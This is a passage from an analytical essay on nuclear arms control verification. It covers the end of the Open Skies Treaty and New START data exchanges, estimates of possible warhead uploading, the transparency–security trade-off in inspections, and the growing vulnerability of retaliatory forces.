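Countryman concedes that the year without routine flights caused no military disaster. One year without a disaster is weak evidence that the flights were unnecessary, since everybody expected them to resume. The year was also not entirely quiet. In November Russia seized Ukrainian naval vessels and their crews, and in December the United States made a special Open Skies flight over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, to show support. That flight was a political signal, and Washington probably learned little from it.

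### Who lost what, and how much of it was nuclear

The losses were very uneven:

| | What the treaty provided | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Few new facts, but pictures it could publish | The world's best spy satellites; patrols outside Russian airspace |
| European members without spy satellites | Flights over parts of Russia they chose themselves | Commercial images; whatever allies share |
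| Ukraine | Its own flights over Russia, and special flights on request | Commercial images; allied intelligence; special flights, but only by the remaining members |
| Russia | Flights over North America and NATO's European bases | Its own satellites, which are weaker than America's |

In 2020 Countryman predicted that all the national security benefits of an American exit would go to Russia, which could keep photographing US bases in Europe. Any such advantage lasted only a year, because Russia gave up those flights when it left the treaty too. Moscow apparently cared more about ending American allies' flights over Russia than about continuing its own over Europe.

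Very little of the lost information concerned nuclear forces. Crews could photograph missile sites and count bombers parked in the open, but satellites had been finding silos since the 1960s. Crews could not see submerged submarines or count the warheads inside a missile, and three days' notice of a flight gave the host country time to move its mobile launchers. Inspectors could count warheads on missiles under a separate agreement, New START.

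The loss therefore hardly changes the calculation of a government considering a nuclear attack. Such a government would be deterred by $r$, the chance that the victim's weapons survive and somebody orders their use, and Open Skies flights revealed little about whether either would happen. Canfil calls the treaty one of the keystones of nuclear trust, which seems too strong.

The treaty had more to do with the conventional crises that might lead to nuclear use. Its cameras were good at finding tanks, aircraft and railway wagons near a border. If NATO mistakes an exercise for an invasion, or the reverse, it may end up in a war with a nuclear power that neither side planned. This is the most credible way that losing Open Skies could raise the risk of nuclear war, but it is indirect. The missing photographs must cause a mistake about conventional forces, the mistake must cause a war, and the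 war must escalate. With numbers chosen purely for illustration, if losing the flights adds a 1 in 100 chance of such a mistake in a given crisis, one mistake in ten leads to war, and one such war in ten becomes nuclear, the added risk is 1 in 10,000 per crisis. That is small compared with the other dangers of a crisis, though perhaps not small enough to ignore given how little the treaty cost.

### Does watching keep the peace?

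The argument against leaving the treaty assumes that states fight less when they can watch each other. Early and Gartzke (2021) tested this in *Spying from Space* by comparing how often pairs of states with and without reconnaissance satellites got into militarised disputes with many casualties between 1950 and 2010. These disputes were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did. Statistical significance means that chance alone would rarely produce such a pattern, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is.

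Their explanation is that a satellite, unlike a human spy, remains useful after the other side knows about it, so an attacker knows that it cannot mass an army in secret. Early and Gartzke add, in an article for Australia's Lowy Institute, that states with satellites have less reason to adopt pre-emptive strategies because they can see that no surprise attack is coming. That would improve crisis stability.

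States with spy satellites also differ from other states in other ways. Early and Gartzke controlled for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. But for much of the period, the few states with spy satellites either had nuclear weapons or were rich and closely allied to a state that did, so it is hard to separate the effect of the satellites from the effect of the weapons.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose satellites have no effect at all. Each year 1 in 1,000 pairs that include a nuclear power has a serious dispute, compared with 5 in 1,000 other pairs. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the pairs with satellites include a nuclear power, but only 10 per cent of the pairs without satellites do. The rates are then

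$$\text{with satellites: } 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5 = 1.4 \qquad \text{without: } 0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.6$$

per 1,000 pairs. Satellites appear to prevent 70 per cent of serious disputes although they prevent none. A researcher can correct for this by comparing only nuclear powers with nuclear powers, and other states with other states. But that comparison needs enough nuclear powers without satellites, and enough states with satellites but no bomb, and history has supplied few of either. Timing is a further problem, because satellites spread during decades in which wars between states may have become rarer for other reasons.

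Serious disputes are also rarer when only the attacker has satellites. This is hard to explain by the idea that satellites prevent surprise, because the victim still cannot see the attack coming. Early and Gartzke's explanation is that everyone knows how much satellites help an attacker, so the weaker side makes concessions instead of fighting. If they are right, some of the peace they found consists of weaker states giving in. But disputes would also be rarer if satellites were simply a mark of powerful states that others are afraid to fight.

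The study makes it more likely that surveillance prevents some wars, but it is much weaker evidence that leaving Open Skies was dangerous. Satellites need no permission and give no notice, and they kept operating after both withdrawals. If being watched from space is what restrains an attacker, the most important surveillance continued. In a second article for Good Authority, Early and Gartzke describe a limited test which suggests that commercial imagery also reduces the risk of attack. That makes the loss of the flights seem even less important, although their data cover only about ten years in which good commercial images were on sale.

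### Ukraine, 2021–22

Russia began massing troops around Ukraine in late 2021, a year after the United States left the Open Skies Treaty. Russia's own membership ended that December, during the build-up. If losing the treaty left European states unable to monitor Russian forces, the effect should have been visible then.

Europe could still see the Russian buildup before the invasion of Ukraine. Commercial satellites photographed the camps and vehicle parks, newspapers printed the pictures, and the United States used satellite imagery to rally its allies. Putin denied that the troops were going to invade, but not that they were there. Gartzke and Early, writing shortly before the invasion, thought that having to attack in full view with a huge force might make Putin hesitate. They also noted that satellites are good for seeing what a military is doing but bad for learning why.

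Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Gartzke and Early wrote afterwards in 360info that many observers had thought Putin was bluffing, and that "even a generally effective deterrent fails some of the time", much as some criminals offend in front of a security camera. One failure cannot refute a statistical finding, but this one should lower confidence in the theory somewhat, because a large, slow and visible land attack is the kind that being watched should discourage most.

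More photographs would not have settled whether Putin was bluffing, because a bluffer and an invader both send tanks to the border. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 20 per cent chance that he meant to invade. If both plans require the same tanks, a perfect picture of the tanks leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. Field hospitals are better evidence. If an invader sets them up nine times in ten and a bluffer three times in ten, seeing them raises the estimate to

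$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.43$$

The missing information was about intentions. An Open Skies crew might have photographed field hospitals, but so could a satellite, and a state that is bluffing and expects to be watched will also put up hospital tents.

The events of 2014 support the same conclusion. Russia took Crimea while the treaty was in force for both powers, using soldiers without insignia whom no aerial camera could have identified. Open Skies flights later observed the much larger Russian force massing on Ukraine's border, although Russia cancelled at least one American flight that April. Countryman suggests that sharing those photographs may have deterred a more open invasion. That is possible, but Russia had other reasons to prefer a war it could deny, and nobody has shown that the photographs changed its plans.

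The invasion also weakens the claim that only treaty photographs can be shown in public. Before it began, the American and British governments released much of their intelligence and in several cases predicted how, when and where the attacks would come. They were right, but their audience had to take much of it on trust from two governments that had been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Photographs certified by Russia's own officers might have won over a few doubters, but most doubters already accepted that the troops were there.

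Eisenhower's idea was partly that a state with nothing to hide could prove it, so Russia's deliberate invasion in February 2022 is only a limited test of the treaty's value. The harder case is a future crisis in which one side prepares for an attack that the other does not intend to make. NATO could still watch Russia by satellite, but Russia's satellites are weaker. The Western debate about Open Skies mostly treated Russian flights over NATO as a concession made in exchange for Western flights over Russia. But the Russian flights also helped crisis stability, because a frightened Russian government is dangerous to everyone. If Russian commanders suspect that a NATO exercise is cover for a first strike, as some Soviet officers may have done in 1983, they can no longer ask to fly over the bases and look.

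## The end of nuclear inspections and data exchanges

New START let American and Russian inspectors count the warheads on each other's missiles, which Open Skies crews could not do from the air. The treaty came into force on 5 February 2011 and allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It expired on 5 February 2026, but it had stopped providing most of its information years earlier.

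### How inspectors counted warheads

The original START treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, so counting launchers gave only a maximum number of warheads. As the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains, New START limited the warheads actually deployed, so each side needed to know how many the other had loaded.

Twice a year, each government declared its total and broke it down by land-based missiles, submarine missiles and individual bases. In between, it reported changes. A U.S. State Department presentation lists 43 types of notification, for events such as flight tests and weapons movements. Every missile had a unique identifying number. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, Russia also had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for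 it.

Inspectors then checked the declarations. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, a State Department table, shows that each side could make 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" visits to other sites. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the hosts at a missile base declared the number of re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere, on every deployed missile there. The inspectors chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles.

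Ten missiles a year may seem a small sample from a force of about 500. But suppose Russia had tried to hide 200 extra warheads by adding one to each of 200 missiles. If the inspectors chose at random, each check had a 40 per cent chance of exposing the deception, and the chance of exposing it within a year was

$$1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 0.994$$

If Russia had instead put three extra warheads on each of 67 missiles, the chance of detection would have been about 76 per cent. With only 20 extra warheads, one per missile, it would have been 34 per cent. The inspections were therefore good at ruling out a large deception but not a small one.

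By 2021 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* reported a total of 23,609 notifications by April 2022.

### How the information stopped

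An older nuclear treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, ended first. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the Trump administration left the treaty in August 2019. The main loss was the ban itself. Little information was lost, because INF inspections had ended in 2001. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on images of debris, that Russia has since fired the 9M729 at Ukraine.

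New START's inspections and data exchanges ended before its limits on weapons did. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in the spring of 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted them. In August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return, complaining that its own inspectors did not have equal access to American sites. The two countries kept exchanging twice-yearly declarations for a few months after the invasion of Ukraine. The last one listed 1,549 Russian warheads on 540 missiles and bombers as of 1 September 2022.

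In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, and on 28 February Russia stopped sending data and notifications. Putin said Russia would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine. The State Department replied that the suspension was legally invalid. The United States stopped sharing its own data in March and its notifications in June. For its last three years, the treaty still limited both arsenals, but each side had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other.

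In *No Losers*, Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on arms-control agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them. New START does not fit this pattern well. Russia openly stopped carrying out the parts that provided information, and the United States let the rest expire.

### Two accounts of the expiry

New START allowed only one extension, which the United States and Russia used in 2021. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States did not accept the offer. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

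Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the official American explanation the next day. In a speech circulated as a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he said that limits agreed in 2010 no longer made sense when China was expanding its arsenal without any limits. New START also did not cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons or some of its new long-range ones. He conceded that the data exchanges and inspections had been useful.

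Russia blames the United States. In July 2026, Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, said Washington had ignored Moscow's constructive proposals because it wanted a free hand, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Vesti. Gatilov acknowledged that Washington was not yet talking about directly increasing its number of warheads, but said it had confirmed it was ready to put stored ones back on its missiles.

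Neither man mentioned his own government's part. Russia ended the exchange of information in 2023, and the United States declined to keep the limits in 2026. Putin's offer would have kept the limits without any way to check them, so accepting it would have done little to provide the information that, on this argument, deterrence needs. *Life after New START* (2026), a post on Podvig's website about Russian nuclear forces, suggested a better reply. Washington could have agreed to the limits on condition that Russia resumed data exchanges and notifications, which do not need a treaty. Inspections do need one, mostly because inspectors need legal immunity. According to the post, Russia would probably have refused, but the request was worth making.

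### The position in December 2026

No successor treaty exists. As New START expired, Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reached an understanding to observe the treaty's limits for another six months. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out that this arrangement had no verification or agreed definitions, so either side could do more or less as it liked. The six months would have ended in August. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

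On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) devotes two sentences to nuclear weapons. The three presidents repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They gave no dates and proposed no limits or inspections. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

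The sentence about nuclear war means little by itself, since the leaders of five nuclear powers, including these three, had already endorsed it in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. A more hopeful sign is that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate (Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026)). But the next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds for saying that a formal two- or three-country dialogue on nuclear arms control would begin (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)).

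### How far the count could drift

Both countries keep spare warheads in storage, and many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they could. Putting the spares back on the missiles is called *uploading*. A missile silo looks the same in satellite images before and after uploading, although the images may show the vehicles and crews that do the work.

The table compares the estimated number of warheads each side has deployed with the most its existing missiles and bombers could carry. The Russian missile figures come from Kristensen and colleagues (2026) and their accompanying table, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026*. The American figures and the Russian bomber maximum come from *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

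| | Russia, deployed | Russia, maximum | US, deployed | US, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 892 | 1,092 | 400 | 800 |
| Submarine missiles | 704 | 928 | 970 | 1,920 |
| **All missiles** | **1,596** | **2,020** | **1,370** | **2,720** |
| Bombers | 200 | 586 | 300 | 780 |

Russia could therefore add about 424 warheads to its missiles, and the United States about 1,350. Bombers matter less here because New START counted each one as a single warhead, however many it could carry.

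The doubt does not reach its full size at once, because uploading takes time. Knox estimates that the United States would need about six months to upload its submarines and several years for its land-based missiles. Suppose that both countries need six months for submarines and four years for land-based missiles, and that they work at a steady pace and in complete secrecy. The most that either could have added since the last reliable count is then:

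| Time since the last reliable count | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 249 | 1,000 |
| 1 year | 274 | 1,050 |
| 4 years | 424 | 1,350 |

More than half of the possible error builds up in the first six months, so exchanging data twice a year was not too frequent.

These are upper limits, and the real uncertainty is smaller. Neither side could load hundreds of extra warheads without some risk of discovery, and neither has much reason to fill every missile. A submarine whose missiles all carry eight warheads cannot fire just one or two warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* therefore gives 400 to 500 extra warheads as a more realistic figure for American submarines than 950.

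The maximum is uncertain too. Knox, using estimates from a year earlier, calculates that Russia could add 728 warheads to its missiles, rather than 424. The analysts also disagree about how many warheads Russia has already deployed. *Current status*, another page on Podvig's site, put the number on missiles at about 1,474 in January 2026, 122 fewer than Kristensen and colleagues estimate. The estimates differ most on the number of warheads on submarines.

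Kristensen and colleagues used to work backwards from the treaty's totals to estimate how many warheads each type of missile carried. They expect confidence in public estimates to keep falling until a new agreement provides fresh data.

### Does an error of this size matter?

*Life after New START* argues that the end of inspections and data exchanges mostly does not deprive the United States of information it needs, because it already knew enough about Russia's forces. On this view, accepting verification was important mainly as a symbol that a state takes its obligations seriously.

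The State Department's 2025 report, by contrast, says that inspections and data exchanges supplied facts that American satellites and other sensors "are not able to provide on their own", and that they would have been "uniquely valuable" for judging whether Russia was complying. Without them, the department could not determine whether Russia had stayed below 1,550 warheads throughout 2024.

But the same report supports much of the sceptics' case. It expresses high confidence that Russia undertook no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, and says only that Russia may have exceeded them by a small number for part of the year. It also concludes that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the finding of a possible small excess came from national technical means, meaning America's own satellites and sensors. So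 a year after the data stopped, the United States was unsure about a small number of warheads, and inspections would have been bad at settling a discrepancy that small.

The basic condition for deterrence also barely depends on this number. Russia already has 1,596 warheads on missiles, enough to aim three at each of America's 400 armed silos and still have nearly 400 left. Another 424 warheads would not help it find American submarines at sea. An American president who thought Russia had 1,600 warheads and learned that it had 2,000 would have no better reason to attack, and hardly any more reason to fear a first strike.

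The sceptics' case is weaker when applied to Moscow. The possible error about American missiles is three times as large, and Russia's satellites are not as good. Lewis expects that the United States may load more warheads onto its submarines as they return to port, and says that the Russians won't know. But the United States holds public hearings and publishes detailed budgets, so Russian analysts have sources that American analysts of Russia lack. The public does not know how well Russia can now count American warheads, and most Western writing on the treaty hardly considers the question.

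### The slow danger: planning for the worst

Losing information could make war more likely in two ways. The slow way is an arms race, in which each government plans for the largest force its rival might have. Suppose that two governments want only equality and start with 1,550 warheads each. If they could count each other's warheads exactly, neither would build more. But if each can estimate the other's total only to within 15 per cent, a cautious government builds up to 1,783 in case the other has that many. The other sees the increase, allows for the same error and builds up to 2,050. After each builds up once more, the larger arsenal exceeds 2,700.

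The American fears of a bomber gap and then a missile gap are good evidence that governments sometimes plan this way.

Russia's short-range nuclear weapons offer a more recent comparison, because no treaty has ever required Russia to let anyone count them. For several years the US government estimated that Russia had somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000, while it knew the treaty's total for long-range weapons exactly. According to Kristensen and colleagues, US Strategic Command predicted five years ago that the short-range force would grow significantly, but that growth has not appeared. They add that the US military tends to favour high, worst-case estimates. DiNanno called this force an intolerable disadvantage when explaining why New START had to end. The comparison is imperfect because most of the launchers for these weapons can also fire conventional ones, which would make the nuclear weapons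 hard to count even if Russia cooperated.

The evidence that losing New START's data has caused a build-up is much weaker. Between February 2023 and February 2026 the information was gone but the limits remained, so this period comes close to testing the effect of missing information alone. As far as American intelligence could tell, Russia stayed near its limit. The Biden administration prepared for a possible increase but did not order one. *Life after New START* says that the American expert and political community has since essentially agreed that the country needs a larger arsenal. It attributes this to China's build-up, facing two large nuclear rivals at once, Russia's record of non-compliance, and optimism about winning arms races. Only the complaint about non-compliance has much to do with missing data. If the United States does upload, the main reason will probably be China, with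 the loss of inspections making it harder to argue for restraint.

The end of the INF Treaty is a clearer case of an agreement's collapse leading to new weapons. DiNanno said in February 2026 that American missiles of the formerly banned ranges were close to deployment. But the collapse removed a ban on these missiles, and the treaty's inspections had already ended.

### The fast danger: misreading a crisis

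The other danger is that a government misinterprets something during a crisis and strikes first. The end of data exchanges could plausibly make this more likely, but there is almost no evidence that it does. When Russia gave notice that a missile was going for repair, analysts had an innocent explanation for a convoy on the road. They also learned from years of such notices what routine activity looked like, which would help them recognise something unusual.

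Nearly four years have passed since the notices stopped, a period that includes much of the war in Ukraine and many Russian nuclear threats. There is no publicly known case from that time in which missing New START data led either side to suspect an attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because governments keep false alarms secret when they can, and because even if the chance of such a mistake were 5 per cent a year, there would be an 81 per cent chance of four years without one.

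A better reason to doubt the fast effect is that New START was not designed for emergencies. The U.S. State Department (2023) explained that most of its notifications existed to help each side verify compliance. The information most useful during an alarm, such as advance notice of a test launch, came from other agreements:

- A 1988 agreement requires notice of launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles. The State Department said in June 2023 that the United States was still sending these notices.
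- A 1989 agreement requires notice of major strategic exercises. The United States was still observing this one too in June 2023.
- The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow carried New START's notifications, but they are older than the treaty. Russia used this channel in November 2024 to warn the United States about half an hour before it fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine.
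- The leaders' hotline dates from 1963 and has its own agreement.

None of these arrangements depended on New START, so they did not end when it expired in February 2026, but the public evidence that they still work predates its expiry. They also cannot guarantee that a notice reaches radar operators. In 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian operators who detected it.

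A gradual buildup of warheads could eventually make a crisis more dangerous. Each American land-based missile now carries one warhead, so an attacker who aims two at each silo, in case one fails, uses two warheads to destroy one. About half of these missiles could carry three, and the attacker would then use two warheads to destroy three. Knox warns that this would give an enemy more reason to strike first and put more pressure on a president to launch on warning. The extra warheads on vulnerable missiles would make a crisis less stable whether or not anyone had counted them correctly, but a government that added them because it was uncertain about its rival would have created the problem for itself.

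The surviving launch agreement also has a gap, because it covers only intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. This did not matter while the INF Treaty was in force, but it meant Russia had no duty under the agreement to announce the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile. Ground-launched missiles of this kind can reach their targets in much less than the half hour an intercontinental missile needs. If both countries station them within range of each other's forces or allies, officers will have the least time to interpret the launches that the 1988 agreement does not require either country to announce.

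## When openness makes a state less secure

Inspections and data exchanges are meant to reassure a government about its rival, but they can also help it plan an attack. Inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned missiles also see where the guards stand, how thick the doors are and which aircraft can't fly. A state may therefore refuse inspections even if it is keeping to every limit.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Their puzzle resembles Fearon's about war, because arming is expensive and rivals could save money by negotiating the same settlement in advance. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors go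 wherever they like, which is much easier than proving its resolve.

### A floor and a ceiling on openness

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B may arm and state A may monitor it. In each period, A either acts against B, for example by attacking or building up its own forces, or offers B a settlement of their dispute. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. B can then try to arm at a cost $k$, and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability $\tau$, which is higher when B lets inspectors in than when B is closed and A has only its own spies and satellites.

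In an arms-control deal, A offers B better terms for as long as A has no evidence that B is arming. Let $S$ be the amount by which the deal leaves the two states better off in total than they would be after it collapsed. Let $G$ be what B would gain by arming successfully, compared with its punishment if A caught it trying, and let $\delta$ (less than 1) be the weight each state gives to the next period's payoffs. A can find terms that keep B honest if

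$$\delta[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda G - k$$

The left-hand side is the surplus B could lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either because B's new weapons appear or because A detects a failed attempt. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The condition sets a minimum for $\tau$. A state that could build a bomb quickly needs closer monitoring. A limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a total ban, because cheating would change the balance of power less.

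If A's own intelligence reaches this minimum, B can stay closed. Otherwise B has to open up, and A must then prefer keeping the deal to exploiting what it has learned about B. This requirement sets a maximum for $\tau$, and if the maximum is below the minimum, no deal is possible.

Simpler, invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose B gains 30 by arming undetected and loses 20 if A catches it, so that B complies only if the chance of detection is at least 60 per cent. The deal is worth 50 to A. Attacking B is worth 35 to A when B is closed, and more as A learns more:

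| Chance of detection | B's choice | A's payoff from attacking, if inspections reveal little else | A's payoff from attacking, if they reveal a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (closed) | Cheats | 35 | 35 |
| 50% | Cheats | 41 | 50 |
| 60% | Complies | 43 | 55 |
| 90% | Complies | 49 | 70 |

If inspections reveal little beyond whether B is cheating, any chance of detection between 60 and 95 per cent supports a deal. If they also reveal a lot of other information, B cheats when the chance of detection is below 60 per cent, and A attacks when it is above 50 per cent. The two states therefore can't reach a deal by negotiating over the number of inspections.

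Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting cheating is. With perfect monitoring, A would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that B stays closed even when everybody knows it is arming. Secrecy protects B's chances in a war, so a refusal to admit inspectors is weak evidence of cheating.

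The model leaves out one of the main benefits of openness. In the model, A already knows what B wants and is unsure only whether B is arming, so it cannot represent two governments that each wrongly expect the other to attack. Inspections that calmed those fears could benefit B as well as A.

### Iraq, battleships and the Cold War

Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, and it had suspended its programmes by 1996. Yet it had repeatedly obstructed inspectors. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq feared inspectors would also learn things that could help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States was helping his opponents try to do so, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The presidential palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The agency that concealed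 the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites connected to his security, and on captured recordings his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

This is good evidence about Iraq's motives, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered palaces, but the United States still invaded four months later. A government already trying to remove Saddam might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed.

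Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check the limits, and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Air forces were harder to limit because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections. Britain resisted, partly because inspectors would have seen how small its military stocks were. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that tolerating such low stocks was "entirely dependent upon the facts remaining unknown to other countries". France was one of those countries, and it relied on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. Openness would have weakened deterrence by showing that Britain lacked the means to keep that promise, though it might also have helped the French plan better.

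The 1972 SALT agreement on missiles succeeded where a similar American proposal had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without inspections. Soviet missiles had also become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union had launched missiles and space rockets from similar-looking pads, but by the 1970s most of its missiles were in silos.

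The INF Treaty needed inspections because the missiles it banned were small and mobile. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but officials in Washington later decided they could not accept this because Soviet inspectors would have had the same access to American factories. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed close monitoring of a single factory. A sensor there could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made at the same site. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

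Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That is an upper limit on the share the trade-off could have caused in these cases, and the true share is probably much lower. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that rivals must want a deal before they can disagree about inspections, and that each fears looking too eager. The model also implies that even an ambitious state would accept a peaceful settlement that reflected its strength, which seems doubtful in Hitler's case.

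### Finding the weapons that retaliate

The most dangerous information for a nuclear state to reveal is the location of the weapons meant to survive a first strike. A submarine at sea or a missile on a truck survives because the attacker doesn't know where to aim. If a navy published its submarines' positions every hour, an attacker could target them, and the navy would lose its deterrent.

No navy does this, but a rival may find the submarines anyway. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making retaliatory forces easier to destroy. In Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 summary of their research, they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They think a strike could now eliminate as many as 200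 silos. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, and no missile leaves its silo before the warheads arrive, the 90 per cent figure gives these results:

| Warheads aimed at each silo | Warheads needed | Silos surviving on average | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 400 | 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 600 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.02 | 2% |

With warheads from 1985, an attack using two per silo would have left about 166 of the 200 silos intact. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains why an attacker can now aim several warheads at the same silo. In the past, a warhead that missed could explode nearby and destroy or deflect the next one. Lieber and Press argue that modern warheads sometimes fail but no longer miss. Accurate warheads can also be less powerful and explode high enough to avoid fallout. This would kill fewer civilians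 and might make a first strike more tempting.

The table supports both sides of the debate. An attack with 600 warheads would probably destroy every silo, which was impossible in 1985. But there is still an 18 per cent chance that a missile survives. If a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker, that is far too high, unless the attacker is almost sure that nobody would fire the missile. An attacker who already expects war might accept the risk.

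Smaller forces are more vulnerable. If an attacker aims two warheads at each silo, the chance that at least one silo survives is 87 per cent for a force of 200 silos but only 18 per cent for a force of 20. Lieber and Press therefore warn that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be destabilising, because they leave an attacker with fewer targets while the means of hitting them keep improving.

Lieber and Press's case about hidden weapons is less certain. In the 1991 Gulf War the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. They think radar satellites, drones and faster data links have since made such searches easier, and they estimated how much of North Korea's road network these sensors could cover. As Ludvik notes, they concede that the result doesn't apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Their evidence on submarines comes from the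 Cold War, because recent data are secret. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object in *Correspondence* (2019) that Lieber and Press offer no technically valid basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable.

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes how, during the Cold War, the United States followed Soviet submarines that many analysts thought nobody could find. The United States laid microphones on the seabed to use a layer of the ocean that carries sound for hundreds of miles. The microphones picked up a submarine's rough position, and aircraft and American submarines then closed in. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet ones they were trailing.

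Christopher Clary, in *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce*, doubts that any of this would persuade a leader to attack, because leaders in a crisis could not be sure of success and protecting weapons still costs less than buying the means to destroy them. He is more worried about accidents, since threatened states may build more weapons and keep them at higher readiness. Nuclear states have had vulnerable forces before. By Clary's count, the United States took 16 years after its first nuclear explosion to field a missile that was mobile or in a hardened silo, the Soviet Union took 14, and China took 17. Ludvik adds that no crisis between a small nuclear power and a great power capable of a first strike has ended in a disarming attack.

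That record is only partly reassuring, because these forces were protected partly by the attacker's doubt about whether it had found them all, and better sensors reduce that doubt.

### What to reveal and what to hide

The United States kept its success against Soviet submarines secret because the Soviet Union could have responded by making them quieter. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call this a clandestine capability, one that may stop working once the enemy learns about it. A new tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a way of disabling the enemy's missiles may not, because the enemy can repair the fault. However, a state can't deter an enemy with a weapon the enemy doesn't know about, and the enemy may not believe in a weapon that the state refuses to demonstrate.

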